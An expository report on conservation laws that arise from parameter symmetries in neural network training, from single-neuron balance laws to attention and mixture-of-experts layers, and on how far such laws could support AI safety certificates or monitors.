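# Conservation laws and symmetries in neural networks, and what they could guarantee for AI safety

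## What is a conserved quantity, and why would AI safety want one?

A conserved quantity is a number, computed from a system's state, that stays constant as the system changes. The best-known example is the energy of an isolated mechanical system, and others include momentum and angular momentum. Physicists value these quantities because they can use them to rule out some behavior without predicting exactly what the system will do. *From Symmetries to Conservation Laws*, an introduction from Heidelberg University, gives the example of a body near a star. The sign of the body's orbital energy alone determines whether it stays bound or escapes.

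Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), also change in steps, and nobody can work out in advance everything a large one will do. AI safety is the field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Some of its researchers hope that networks have conserved quantities too, and that these could limit a network's behaviour as energy limits an orbit. Mathematicians have already proved exact conservation laws for an idealised form of training, but it is far less clear whether such laws limit anything a user or regulator would care about.

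### The pendulum

Take a rigid pendulum that swings in a plane without friction, and choose units in which its mass, its length and the strength of gravity all equal 1. Two numbers describe it completely at any instant: its angle θ from the vertical, with θ = 0 when it hangs straight down, and its angular velocity ω. The pair (θ, ω) is the pendulum's *state*. Newton's second law fixes how the state changes, with a prime for "rate of change":

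θ′ = ω,  ω′ = −sin θ.

A *trajectory* is the path of states that follows from one starting state. The energy is

E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ,

where the first term comes from motion and the rest from height. Along any trajectory,

E′ = ωω′ + θ′ sin θ = −ω sin θ + ω sin θ = 0,

so E never changes. It is a conserved quantity.

All the states that share one value of E form a *level set*, here a curve in the plane of θ and ω. Reed College's *Hamiltonian systems*, lecture notes that cover the same pendulum, proves for a wide class of mechanical systems that each trajectory stays on the level set where it began. We can therefore find how far the pendulum will swing without solving the equations of motion. If it starts at its lowest point with ω = 1, then E = 1/2. At the top of the swing ω = 0, so 1 − cos θ = 1/2 and θ is 60 degrees, which the pendulum will never swing past. Starting at ω = 1.9 gives a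 limit of about 144 degrees. At ω = 2 the energy reaches 2, its value when the pendulum balances upright. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, shows that this value separates swinging back and forth from rotating in full circles.

E determines which curve the pendulum is on, but not where it is on that curve at a given moment. Above E = 2, clockwise and anticlockwise rotation have the same energy, so someone worried only about clockwise rotation would need to know more than E.

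An *invariant* is any property that stays true as a system evolves, and a conserved quantity is the special case in which the property is an equality. The difference matters when the pendulum has friction. With a drag term, the equation of motion becomes ω′ = −sin θ − cω for some positive c, and the same calculation gives E′ = −cω². Energy decreases, so the equality "E = 1/2" fails, but the inequality "E ≤ 1/2" still holds, and so does the 60-degree limit. Safety arguments mostly need inequalities, and control engineers have a general method for proving them, the barrier certificate, which doesn't require a conserved quantity.

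### Noether's theorem and its premise

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether showed that conserved quantities such as the pendulum's energy come from symmetries. Her theorem is why people who notice a symmetry in a neural network look for a conservation law.

A *symmetry* is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, and a claim of symmetry must specify what that is. Turning an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees leaves its shape unchanged. Replacing (θ, ω) by (−θ, −ω) leaves the pendulum's energy unchanged and turns each trajectory into its mirror image. Noether's result concerns *continuous* symmetries, which can be made as small as one likes, such as a rotation through any angle or a shift in time by any interval. The pendulum's reflection does not qualify because it cannot be made arbitrarily small.

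Her result also concerns a specific quantity, the *action*. For many mechanical systems, physicists can write down a function L of positions and velocities, called the Lagrangian. The action of any imaginable path is L added up over time along that path. Among all paths between two given endpoints, the system follows one whose action is stationary, meaning that a slight change of path leaves the action the same to first order. A rule of this form is called a *variational principle*. In *Invariant Variation Problems*, Noether (1918) proved that each continuous symmetry of the action gives a conserved quantity.

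Vastola (2025), in *Dynamical symmetries in the fluctuation-driven regime*, states the textbook version. Suppose that a small transformation moves each coordinate xᵢ by ε δxᵢ, and that L changes, to first order in ε, by nothing more than ε times the time derivative of some function K. Then

J = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ′) δxᵢ − K

stays constant along every path that obeys the equations of motion. For the pendulum, L is the energy of motion minus the energy of height, ω²/2 − (1 − cos θ). A small shift in time moves θ by ε times ω and changes L by ε times its own time derivative, so δθ = ω and K = L. The formula gives J = ω² − L = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, which is E. Energy stays constant because the pendulum's Lagrangian is the same at every hour.

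A symmetry of the equations of motion does not by itself guarantee a conservation law. For Noether's theorem to apply, there must be an action, and the symmetry must leave that action unchanged. The pendulum with friction has equations that are the same at every hour, so starting it later only shifts its trajectory in time, but it still loses energy. In her abstract, Noether contrasts equations that arise from variational problems with arbitrary equations that merely have a symmetry, and claims much more precise results for the former.

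Vastola writes that most dynamical systems of interest in neuroscience and AI have no nontrivial variational principle, and he names two common obstacles. One is the lack of inertia. A pendulum at its lowest point may be moving left or right, depending on its velocity, but in most other systems the present position alone determines the next move. The other is that the rule of motion is usually not the slope of any single function. So before using Noether's theorem to infer a conserved quantity from a network's continuous symmetry, we need to show that the network has a nontrivial variational principle. Even without one, the network may still have a conserved quantity, and it can be possible to prove this directly from the equations of motion, as in the calculation of E′ above.

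### Three kinds of time in a neural network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its *weights*. It works in *layers*: each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the result to the next layer. To train the network, engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones, averaged over many examples. *Gradient descent* then computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

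new w = old w − η ∇Loss(w),

where w is the whole list of weights and η is the step size. A training run repeats this step a great many times.

"Conserved" means "constant over time", and a network has at least three things that can play the part of time.

During training, the state is the list of weights, and the trajectory is the route they take, step by step, from their random start to their final values. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that keeps its starting value throughout training. The working definition, which goes back to Marcotte and colleagues in 2023, requires this for every starting point and every dataset, including data that nobody has collected yet. Some laws meet this strong requirement, but they hold for gradient flow, the ideal limit of infinitely small steps. *Symmetries, flat minima, and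 the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) notes that the finite steps of real gradient descent may change the values.

A network's layers can also be treated as steps in time. With the weights fixed, the list of numbers computed from a single input changes from layer to layer. This most resembles motion in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to the list instead of replacing it. Gadzinski (2024) asked whether Noether's theorem applies to such processes and answered that it does, but was not sure whether the resulting quantities mean anything.

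The last kind of time is the time during which people use the model. A language model writes a word, reads back what it has written and writes the next. An agent, a model that can take actions, issues a command, sees the result and issues another. Such a sequence is called a *rollout*. Its state has to include everything that influences the next step: the text so far, any stored memory, and whatever part of the outside world the agent can affect. Most research on conservation over this kind of time deals with the simpler problem of predicting physical systems. *Noether Networks* (Alet et al., 2021) presents sequence predictors that learn a useful conserved quantity and enforce it while predicting, and reports that this improves their predictions.

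Most of the exact conservation laws concern training, while most of the harm that worries safety researchers happens during use. A law about one does not carry over to the other without a separate argument. Once training stops, an ordinary model's weights stay fixed, so every function of the weights is constant during use. This is true of harmless and dangerous models alike, so it doesn't rule out any harm.

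### Certificates, monitors and evidence

A conservation law that covers the right kind of time can serve a safety case as a "certificate", a "monitor" or "evidence". This report uses these labels for convenience, and they are not an established scheme. The pendulum shows how the three roles differ.

A *certificate* is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a bound holds for every state in a stated region. For example, a certificate could prove that a pendulum starting with E ≤ 1/2 always stays within 60 degrees, provided that the rod is rigid and nothing pushes the pendulum. This covers infinitely many starting states that nobody has tried, but it doesn't apply if somebody pushes the pendulum.

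A *monitor* is a check that runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when a quantity leaves its expected range. For the pendulum, a monitor could measure θ and ω ten times a second, compute E, and raise an alarm if E leaves the range from 0.49 to 0.51. Most pushes would trigger the alarm, so the monitor is useful when the certificate's assumptions fail. But it detects a push only after the push has happened, and it misses a blow that exactly reverses the pendulum's velocity, because that leaves E unchanged.

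*Evidence* is weaker than a certificate, but it is often all that is available. Suppose someone films a thousand swings and none passes 60 degrees. If those swings are a fair, independent sample of the conditions of use, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. We cannot use the film to estimate the rate under conditions outside the sample. Ordinary testing of AI models provides this kind of evidence, as does observing that some quantity stayed nearly constant in every measured run.

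In AI, the most visible demand for certificates comes from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its Safeguarded AI programme is meant to show that "AI with quantitative safety guarantees" is a practical line of research, starting with at least one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid. A narrow domain is a sensible choice because engineers can write down its state and unsafe region. Still, a proof can cover the wrong property. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) examines decoders that turn recordings of brain activity into commands for a machine, and warns that a certificate can indicate safety under one formal property while the device performs worse in use under disturbances that matter for the task. The danger is, if anything, greater with a conserved quantity, because the mathematics determines which quantity is conserved and the safety engineer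 can't choose a different one.

### The hope, and who holds it

*PSA*, a forum post about symmetries of the loss, accepts that the continuous symmetries of neural networks produce conserved quantities in training, but calls these quantities "mostly boring". It also gives the plainest version of the hope many readers have when they learn of these symmetries, which is that training should have something comparable to the energy and momentum that symmetry gives physics.

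A broader statement came from Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a weekend hackathon held from 25 to 27 July 2025. Apart Research, which organises short research events on AI safety, ran it with PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other sciences into the field, and Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in networks during training. The event was small, with $2,000 in prizes, and the organisers expected mostly incremental results, but they stated the problem clearly. One of their five problem areas, on quantitative bounds on AI behaviour, starts from the observation that today's systems offer few provable guarantees. The organisers wanted guarantees that would hold even when a model's capabilities exceed anything current tests cover. The listed tasks include bounding a model's outputs when the inputs shift or an adversary tampers with them, and quantifying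 rare but catastrophic failures. The case for involving physicists is that they routinely bound the behaviour of systems under noise, drift and instability.

Conservation laws are one candidate answer to the organisers' question, although that problem area's suggested directions don't include them and instead cover control theory, chaos, rare events and the stability of training. They were an unsurprising proposal, since the mentors included Daniel Kunin, who had applied Noether's theorem to gradient descent with Hidenori Tanaka in 2021. PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence and, as it announced in *Introducing PIRAMID*, set up a research division that uses statistical physics to explain the inner workings of models. This approach puts understanding first, and guarantees may follow.

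CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) goes further, imagining network architectures whose design guarantees safety properties. *Alignment from equivariance* applies a similar idea to ethics. A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. The post suggests that a model should respond equivalently to morally equivalent situations, and that one might build the network so that it must. This would be a symmetry of the function the network computes. It involves no time and no conserved quantity, and whoever builds the network must first decide which situations count as equivalent.

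The most ambitious claim is in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), which defines intelligence in terms of conserved quantities and measurable physical flows. From that definition it derives a notion of safety that is supposed to hold whatever the system's material, architecture or programming. A law that applies to every computer regardless of its program may limit how much work the computer can do per joule, but it is not enough to distinguish a helpful program from a harmful one that draws the same power.

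Specialists in conserved quantities don't always claim that they would make AI safer. In a September talk, *AI for Science & Science For AI*, Yu (2026) argued that the conserved quantities that come from a network's symmetries govern training and can speed it up. Her abstract makes no claim about safety.

In their call for entries, the hackathon's organisers warned that terms with exact meanings in physics, such as universality, causality and locality, may not map cleanly onto AI systems. They told participants not to confuse an analogy with a universal law. The same warning could apply to "conservation". In mechanics, the term is used with a defined state, a time and usually an action. For a neural network, researchers have to specify each of these before they can check whether a quantity stays constant.

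## Which quantities does training conserve, and where do they come from?

Exact conservation laws are easy to find in networks trained by gradient flow. Even a network with a single hidden neuron has one.

### The balance law for one neuron

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

The neuron multiplies its input x by the ingoing weight w₁, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The network then multiplies the result by the outgoing weight w₂.

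Pick any positive number a, multiply w₁ by a and divide w₂ by a. Because max(0, az) = a · max(0, z) when a is positive, the two changes cancel and f stays the same. This rescaling is a *parameter symmetry*, a change of the weights that leaves the network's function the same. The loss L depends on the weights only through f, so it stays the same too:

L(aw₁, w₂/a) = L(w₁, w₂) for every a > 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to a and then set a = 1. The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so

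w₁ ∂L/∂w₁ − w₂ ∂L/∂w₂ = 0.

Geometrically, the gradient of the loss is at right angles to the vector (w₁, −w₂), which is the direction in which the rescaling starts to move the weights. Under gradient flow each weight moves at a rate equal to minus its own slope, w₁′ = −∂L/∂w₁ and w₂′ = −∂L/∂w₂. Therefore

d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = 2w₁w₁′ − 2w₂w₂′ = −2(w₁ ∂L/∂w₁ − w₂ ∂L/∂w₂) = 0.

This is the *balance law*. The derivation works for any data and any differentiable loss that depends only on the network's outputs.

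Suppose the training data consist of one example, input 1 with target 2, and the loss is the squared error. Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 2 fits the example perfectly, and all these pairs give the network the same function. The balance law determines which pair training reaches. If the weights start at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, then w₁² − w₂² = 0, and gradient flow ends at w₁ = w₂ = √2. If they start at w₁ = √3 and w₂ = 0, then w₁² − w₂² = 3, and the flow ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.

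### From one neuron to whole layers

A neuron in a larger network has a vector v of ingoing weights and a vector u of outgoing weights. By the same argument, the difference of their squared lengths, ‖u‖² − ‖v‖², stays constant during training. If the neuron also adds a number (a *bias*) before the ReLU, the bias counts as one more ingoing weight.

A hidden layer with r neurons therefore has r balance laws. Adding them up shows that the sum of the squares of the layer's outgoing weights, minus the sum of the squares of its ingoing weights, stays constant. Each sum is the squared *Frobenius norm* of a weight matrix. In a deep ReLU network without biases, this holds at every hidden layer, so all the weight matrices gain or lose squared norm at the same rate.

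If we drop the ReLU, the network becomes linear and has more symmetries, because we can mix neurons as well as rescale them. Gradient flow then also conserves u_k·u_l − v_k·v_l for every pair of hidden neurons k and l. With 100 hidden neurons, a ReLU layer has 100 laws of this type and a linear layer has up to 5,050.

### Testing and counting the laws

Researchers knew these laws by 2018, but they didn't know whether there were others. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) settled this question for some two-layer networks under the strict definition, which requires a law to hold from every starting point and on every dataset.

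A conserved quantity must stay constant during training on every dataset, because requiring this for only one dataset would make the notion nearly trivial. On one fixed dataset, gradient flow follows a single curve through each point of weight space. With D weights, there are always D − 1 independent functions that stay constant along these curves, away from points where the flow stops. But writing them down would usually amount to solving the training problem itself.

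Because the loss on a dataset is a sum over examples, we can check the definition one example at a time. A function h of the weights is a conservation law exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on every possible example, at every setting of the weights. For the single neuron, h = w₁² − w₂² has gradient (2w₁, −2w₂), and the loss on any example that activates the neuron has a gradient proportional to (w₂, w₁). The dot product of these two vectors is 2w₁w₂ − 2w₂w₁ = 0, so h is conserved.

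If h is a conservation law, so is h², which tells us nothing new. Marcotte and colleagues therefore count laws as independent only if their gradients are linearly independent at every point. Suppose that the loss gradients of all possible examples span r dimensions at some setting of the network's D weights. A law's gradient must be perpendicular to all of these loss gradients, so there can be at most D − r independent laws.

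The true number can be smaller, for the same reason that a car can get into a parking space beside it. The state of a car has three coordinates, two for position and one for heading. A simplified car can only roll along its heading or turn on the spot, and neither motion carries it sideways. Yet a driver who alternates the two can shift the car sideways, so no function of position and heading stays constant under both motions, although they span only two of the three directions. Mathematicians call the extra direction the *Lie bracket* of the two motions. For motions given by vector fields A and B, with matrices of partial derivatives ∂A and ∂B, it is

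[A, B] = (∂A)B − (∂B)A.

A conservation law must also stay constant along the brackets of the loss gradients, and along brackets of those brackets. The gradients and all these brackets span the *Lie algebra* that the gradients generate. If this algebra spans r̄ directions throughout a neighbourhood of a point, there are exactly D − r̄ independent laws near that point.

For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the brackets add no new directions, and the r balance laws are complete. A network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 hidden neurons has 2,000 weights and 100 laws, so training can still move the weights in 1,900 independent directions. For two-layer linear networks, one round of brackets adds directions, and the known laws are again complete. Both proofs assume that the loss can push the output in any direction, as the squared error can. For deeper networks, Marcotte and colleagues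 had only numerical evidence, from a program that found no further laws in small examples.

### Why this is not Noether's theorem

The derivation resembles Noether's theorem in that it goes from a symmetry to a conserved quantity. *Neural Mechanics* (2020), by Kunin and colleagues, calls the resemblance striking and works out how different symmetries confine gradient flow to different surfaces. Rescaling confines it to a hyperbola, as in the case of the single neuron. Some networks normalise a layer's output, so multiplying the weights w before the normalisation by a positive number has no effect. Gradient flow then conserves ‖w‖² and stays on a sphere. If adding the same number to every weight in a group has no effect, gradient flow conserves the sum of those weights and stays on a flat surface.

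Noether's theorem doesn't apply to gradient flow, because gradient flow doesn't come from an action. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) point out in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that the equation θ′ = −∇L, where θ is the list of all weights, specifies the motion directly. If χ(θ) is the direction in which a symmetry moves the weights, then θ′ is always perpendicular to χ. This gives a conserved quantity if χ is the gradient of some function h, because then h′ = ∇h·θ′ = 0. For the single neuron, (w₁, −w₂) is half the gradient of w₁² − w₂², so w₁² − w₂² is conserved. But many vector fields are not the gradient of any function, so a symmetry doesn't always give a conserved quantity this way.

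Nguyen and Montúfar show the consequence in a small linear network, f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V are 2×2 matrices. For any invertible 2×2 matrix S, replacing U by US and V by V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the function unchanged. S has four entries, and the network has four independent continuous symmetries:

- stretch the first column of U and shrink the first column of V
- do the same with the second columns
- mix the two columns symmetrically, in opposite senses in U and V
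- rotate the two columns into each other, by the same angle in U and V.

The columns of U are u₁ and u₂, and those of V are v₁ and v₂. The stretches give the conserved quantities ‖u₁‖² − ‖v₁‖² and ‖u₂‖² − ‖v₂‖², and the symmetric mixing gives u₁·u₂ − v₁·v₂. The rotation gives no conserved quantity because it is not the gradient of any function h. It moves u₁ in the direction u₂, and u₂ in the direction −u₁. In a gradient field, the derivative of one weight's component with respect to a second weight equals the derivative of the second weight's component with respect to the first, since both are the same second derivative of h. For matching entries of u₁ and u₂, these derivatives are +1 and −1.

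That alone doesn't prove there is no fourth law, because multiplying a field by a suitable function, or adding multiples of other symmetries to it, can sometimes turn it into a gradient. The Lie brackets do rule one out. The network has 8 weights. When U and V are invertible, the loss gradients span 4 directions, which leaves 8 − 4 = 4 symmetries. Together with the brackets, they span 5, which leaves 8 − 5 = 3 laws. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, in general, the number of symmetries exceeds the number of laws by the number of directions the brackets add.

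Because this law is missing, the trained function and the conserved values together don't always determine the weights. For example, suppose U and V are both the identity matrix, so that all three conserved quantities are zero. Rotating the columns of both matrices by the same angle changes the weights but not the function or the three quantities. With r hidden neurons, and at least r inputs and r outputs, there are r² symmetries and r(r+1)/2 laws, so for large r almost half of the symmetries produce no law.

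Conversely, every conservation law comes from a symmetry, although the symmetry may be defined only for small changes of the weights. The symmetry moves the weights along the gradient of the conserved quantity. This correspondence includes laws that earlier Noether-style constructions missed. For instance, the network f(x) = w₁e^{2w₂}x computes the same function if we multiply w₁ by e^{−2g} and add g to w₂. The direction of this change is (−2w₁, 1), which is the gradient of w₂ − w₁². Gradient flow therefore conserves w₂ − w₁², which is not a difference of squares.

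### Attention

Most language models are *transformers*, networks built around a component called *attention*, which lets each token (a word or a piece of one) draw on the others. Write the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Apart from a constant factor, one attention head computes

softmax(X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ) X V Oᵀ,

where Q, K, V and O are weight matrices (query, key, value and output), and *softmax* turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Q and K affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, and V and O only through VOᵀ. Each pair therefore has the same symmetries as U and V in the linear network, and gradient flow conserves every entry of

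QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) that a single head has only these laws, as long as its matrices have full rank. They store the matrices transposed, so they write QQᵀ − KKᵀ. With token vectors of length 768 and 64 columns in each matrix, a head has 196,608 weights and 4,160 laws, or about one law for every 47 weights.

Transformers in practice add the outputs of many attention heads. Each head has its own conservation laws, but the 2025 paper left open whether combining heads creates new ones. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* announced a proof in 2026 that it does not. Nguyen and Montúfar object that the proof derives the right differential equations for a law but doesn't show that, near a typical point, every solution is a function of the known quantities. They give their own proof, which covers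 *grouped-query attention*, a memory-saving variant in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. In each group, training conserves ΣᵢQᵢᵀQᵢ − KᵀK, where the sum runs over the query matrices that share the key matrix K. The value and output matrices have a matching law. Ordinary multi-head attention is the case with one query matrix per key matrix. The result holds near parameter settings where all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ. The proof dates from September 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

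Such results are stated only near a given point because they can fail over the whole parameter space. For the single linear neuron f(x) = w₁w₂x, the level set w₁² − w₂² = 1 has two separate branches, one with w₁ positive and one with w₁ negative, and gradient flow can't cross between them. A function that takes one value on the first branch and another on the second is therefore also conserved, though it isn't a function of w₁² − w₂² alone.

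### Other modern components

Attention is only part of a transformer, and small design changes in the other parts can create or remove conservation laws. The table lists components for which mathematicians have now worked out the laws. A *SwiGLU* layer multiplies two versions of its input together. A *mixture-of-experts* layer has a gate that sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes. *Rotary encoding* encodes each token's position by rotating the queries and keys used in attention.

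| Component | What gradient flow conserves | Symmetry behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution layers with ReLU | For each hidden channel, squared size of outgoing filters minus that of ingoing filters | Rescaling a channel | Marcotte and colleagues (2025) |
| Final classification layer with softmax | For each input feature, the sum of its weights over all classes | Adding the same number to every class's score | Marcotte and colleagues (2025) |
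| Feedforward layer with GELU or SiLU | Nothing | None | *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* |
| Feedforward layer with SwiGLU | For each hidden unit, squared size of its output weights minus that of its linear input weights | Rescaling the linear branch | *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* |
| Attention with rotary encoding | For each pair of columns, squared size in Q minus squared size in K; also VᵀV − OᵀO | Rescaling a pair of columns; mixing columns of V and O | *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* |
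| Mixture-of-experts with a softmax gate | The sum of the gate's weight vectors; also each expert's own laws | Adding one vector to every expert's gate weights | *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* |

GELU and SiLU are smooth curves that look much like ReLU, but they don't have its rescaling symmetry. GELU(az) is not a · GELU(z), so the balance laws that follow from that symmetry fail too. GELU became the standard choice in early transformers such as BERT. In a standard transformer block, the hidden part of the feedforward layer is four times as wide as a token vector, so the feedforward layer holds two thirds of the block's weights. With GELU, those weights have no law of their own. The SwiGLU layers in more recent models such as LLaMA have one law per hidden unit, but it doesn't involve the weights inside SiLU.

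Rotary encoding reduces the number of conservation laws for a related reason. It inserts a rotation between Q and Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A change to Q and the matching change to K now cancel only if the change commutes with these rotations. For each pair of columns, this leaves rescaling, which gives one law, and rotation, which gives none. A head with 64 columns therefore has 32 laws for its queries and keys, compared with 2,080 in ordinary attention.

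*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* also states that mixture-of-experts laws stay the same if the gate uses normalised sigmoids, where each expert's share is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of its score z, divided by the total over all experts. This can't be right as stated for the gate's own law, which conserves the sum of the gate's weight vectors. A law's gradient must be the direction of a symmetry, so adding the same vector to all the weight vectors would have to be a symmetry. But that raises every expert's score by the same amount, which changes the shares under a sigmoid gate. If two experts have scores 0 and 2, the sigmoid gate gives the weaker one 36 per cent. Adding 5 to both scores raises its share to almost 50 per cent. With a softmax gate, its share is 12 per cent before and after.

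### What happens when components combine

Modern networks consist of many blocks with *skip connections*, which add a block's input to its output. A skip connection contains no weights, so it doesn't affect the derivatives with respect to the weights, and the block has the same conservation laws with or without it. Marcotte and colleagues also proved in 2025 that, in the residual networks and simplified transformers they studied, the whole network's conservation laws that involve only one block's weights are exactly the laws of that block on its own.

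Scaling up the last layer of one residual block and scaling down the first layer of the next does not leave the network's output unchanged, because the skip connection also feeds an unscaled copy of the signal into the second layer. For convolutional residual networks whose ingoing filters are as long as the signal, the 2025 paper proves that no non-constant conservation law depends on these two layers alone.

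Laws that mix the weights of several whole blocks are harder to exclude. A numerical search found none in networks with two residual blocks and more than one input dimension, but they do occur with a single input dimension. The paper gives an example with two residual ReLU neurons and four weights. This network has two balance laws in general, but three laws in the region where three particular weights share a sign, because every example there moves the four weights along the same line, which leaves 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities.

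A complete list of conservation laws for a whole deep network is rare. Nguyen and Montúfar give one for certain *polynomial* networks, whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power p, and say they know of no earlier example for a deep architecture. Multiplying a neuron's ingoing weights by a multiplies its output by aᵖ, so dividing its outgoing weights by aᵖ keeps the network's output the same. The corresponding conserved quantity is the squared size of the ingoing weights minus p times that of the outgoing weights.

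For deep linear networks with L square layers of width D, Nguyen and Montúfar give only an upper bound of (L − 1)D² independent laws. For two layers of width 2, the bound is 4 but the true number is 3. There is still no proof that the known laws for deep ReLU networks are complete. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* treats components in isolation, and its method, which extends the network's function to complex numbers, does not work for layer normalisation or stacked attention layers. So we know many laws that a full-size language model would obey under gradient flow, but nobody has proved that the list is complete.

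### Laws that depend on the data

All these laws hold for every dataset. If we consider only certain datasets, fewer gradients can occur, so more laws may hold. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) studies data with a symmetry, such as a set of images that contains the mirror image of each picture. Engineers often create such a symmetry through *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of every example to the dataset. Unlike the symmetries above, this kind leaves the dataset unchanged and doesn't directly involve the weights.

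Whether new laws appear depends on the loss. For a simple linear model they do appear with the squared error. The model has three weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Augment each example with its cyclic shifts, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃) comes with (x₃, x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃, x₁), all with the same label. Split the weights into their mean and their deviations from the mean, and call the vector of deviations p. Averaged over the three shifts, the squared error depends on p only through its length. Gradient flow then gives

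p′ = −2βp,

where β is a number that depends on the data and is never negative. The deviations shrink, or at worst stand still, but they keep their proportions. Galley and colleagues express this as the conserved quantity

I = (w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃),

wherever the denominator isn't zero. Weights that start at (4, 1, 1) have deviations (2, −1, −1) and I = 1. When the deviations have shrunk to (1, −0.5, −0.5), I is still 1. On data without the symmetry, I generally changes.

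The dataset has only three shifts, but every rotation of p leaves the averaged loss unchanged, because squared error depends only on averages of products of two inputs, and those averages are the same under any rotation. This time a rotation does yield a conservation law. Its vector field is still not a gradient, but dividing it by ‖p‖² makes it the gradient of the angle of p, so gradient flow conserves that angle. The same division fails for UVᵀ, where the Lie brackets of the loss gradients move the weights along the rotation itself.

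Six training runs tested this, each with 150 ordinary gradient-descent steps on four random examples, or twelve after augmentation. With augmentation, the quantity I stayed constant almost to machine precision, while without it I changed by several orders of magnitude more. Finite steps don't break this law because each one multiplies p by a number, which leaves its proportions unchanged. Most conservation laws hold less well under the optimisers that people actually use.

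They found a similar law for Lightning Attention, a form of attention without the softmax. If the training data include every rotation of the token vectors and the rotations don't change the labels, gradient flow with squared error conserves the *column space* of Q, K and V taken together, which is the set of all linear combinations of their columns. In the experiment, token vectors had eight dimensions and each of the three matrices had one column, so the column space was three-dimensional. The researchers approximated the infinite set of rotations with 4,096 random ones and their negatives. The column space drifted slightly, but by several orders of magnitude less than in training without the rotated data.

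A *margin loss*, such as the logistic loss for two-class problems, depends on the output and the label only through their product. Galley and colleagues prove that if such a loss is a smooth function with an infinite power series, and the symmetry group is finite, then for almost every starting point data symmetry adds no conservation laws. The infinitely many terms of the series provide enough independent equations to recover each original gradient from the averaged ones, so averaging removes none of the directions in which training can move. The exceptions are starting points where the network already treats transformed inputs in a matching way, or nearly so.

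Neither theorem covers the usual training of a language model. The loss is the cross-entropy over a large vocabulary, which depends on the scores of all the words at once, so it is neither a squared error nor a margin loss. Web text also has no exact symmetry of the required kind, unless someone adds one by augmentation.

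## Do these laws survive the optimisers people actually use?

Real training takes finite steps, usually on small random batches of data, and most engineers add weight decay, momentum or an adaptive rule such as Adam. Small steps make the conserved quantities drift slowly, by an amount we can calculate. Adam, which most large training runs are based on, breaks nearly all the laws outright.

### One step of gradient descent

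Take the single neuron again, and write g₁ and g₂ for the slopes of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂. A step of gradient descent replaces w₁ by w₁ − ηg₁ and w₂ by w₂ − ηg₂. Expanding the squares gives

Δ(w₁² − w₂²) = −2η(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂) + η²(g₁² − g₂²).

The rescaling symmetry makes the first bracket zero at every setting of the weights, so

Δ(w₁² − w₂²) = η²(g₁² − g₂²).

The formula is exact for a step of any size. Suppose w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the input and the target are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 2, so the error is 1 and the gradients are g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 2. With η = 0.1, the new weights are 1.9 and 0.8. The balance w₁² − w₂² falls from 3 to 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97, and the formula gives the same change, 0.01 × (1 − 4) = −0.03.

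In this example g₁ = ew₂ and g₂ = ew₁, where e is the current error, so each step multiplies the balance by 1 − η²e². The drift per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the network learns, and the balance settles at about 2.958. Halving η to 0.05 divides the drift of the first step by four, but training then needs about twice as many steps. The balance settles at about 2.981, so the total drift falls from 0.042 to 0.019, a factor of only about 2.3.

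Laws that are linear in the weights don't drift, because their change has no squared term. For example, a final classification layer with softmax conserves the sum of a feature's weights over all classes. The gradients of those weights add up to zero, so a gradient step of any size doesn't change the sum.

### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. A conservation law holds for every dataset, and a batch is just a small dataset, so the first-order change in the conserved quantity is zero for each batch.

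Marcotte and colleagues turned this observation into a bound in 2025. Let h be a conservation law with bounded second derivatives, θₖ the weights after k steps, and τᵢ the size of step i. Then

E|h(θₖ) − h(θ₀)| ≤ ½ C_h C_L (τ₀² + τ₁² + … + τₖ₋₁²),

where E means the average over the random choice of batches. C_h is a limit on the size of h's matrix of second derivatives, and C_L is a limit on the average squared length of the batch gradient at every step. With a constant step size τ, the bound is ½ C_h C_L τ²k, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps shrink as τ₀/(k + 1), the sum of their squares stays finite, and so does the bound, however long training lasts.

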